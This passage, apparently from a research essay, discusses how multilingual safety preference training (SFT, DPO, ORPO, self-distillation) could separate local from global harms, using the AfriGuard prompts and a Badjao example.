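Researchers have tested only part of this. Aakanksha and colleagues mixed local and global harms in SFT and DPO, and *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) did so in DPO and ORPO, with 1,138 global and 17,439 local questions. Neither study combined native pairs with a loss that copies English preferences. That combination would be fairly easy to test with AfriGuard's prompts and refusals, although someone would have to add unsafe answers. The published experiments on MPO, MLC and self-distillation also don't restrict agreement between languages to shared harms.

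Choosing $s(x)$ would be harder. Annotators may disagree about what counts as local, which could partly explain why the local share in Aakanksha and colleagues' data varied so much between languages. A local harm can also have a good English answer, as the AfriGuard results suggest, and a low $s(x)$ would discard that answer. It might work better to have native speakers review the model's English answers and copy only the ones they accept.

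Neither change to the loss gives a model knowledge it lacks. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* asks whether cultural adaptation is a matter of alignment or of knowledge, and the Badjao example involves both. Preference training can teach a model to challenge a demeaning question, but the model also has to know who the Badjao are. With self-distillation, a developer could give the teacher the relevant facts by adding a native speaker's short explanation to its prompt. This is also untested, and the student might learn only the cases in its training data.
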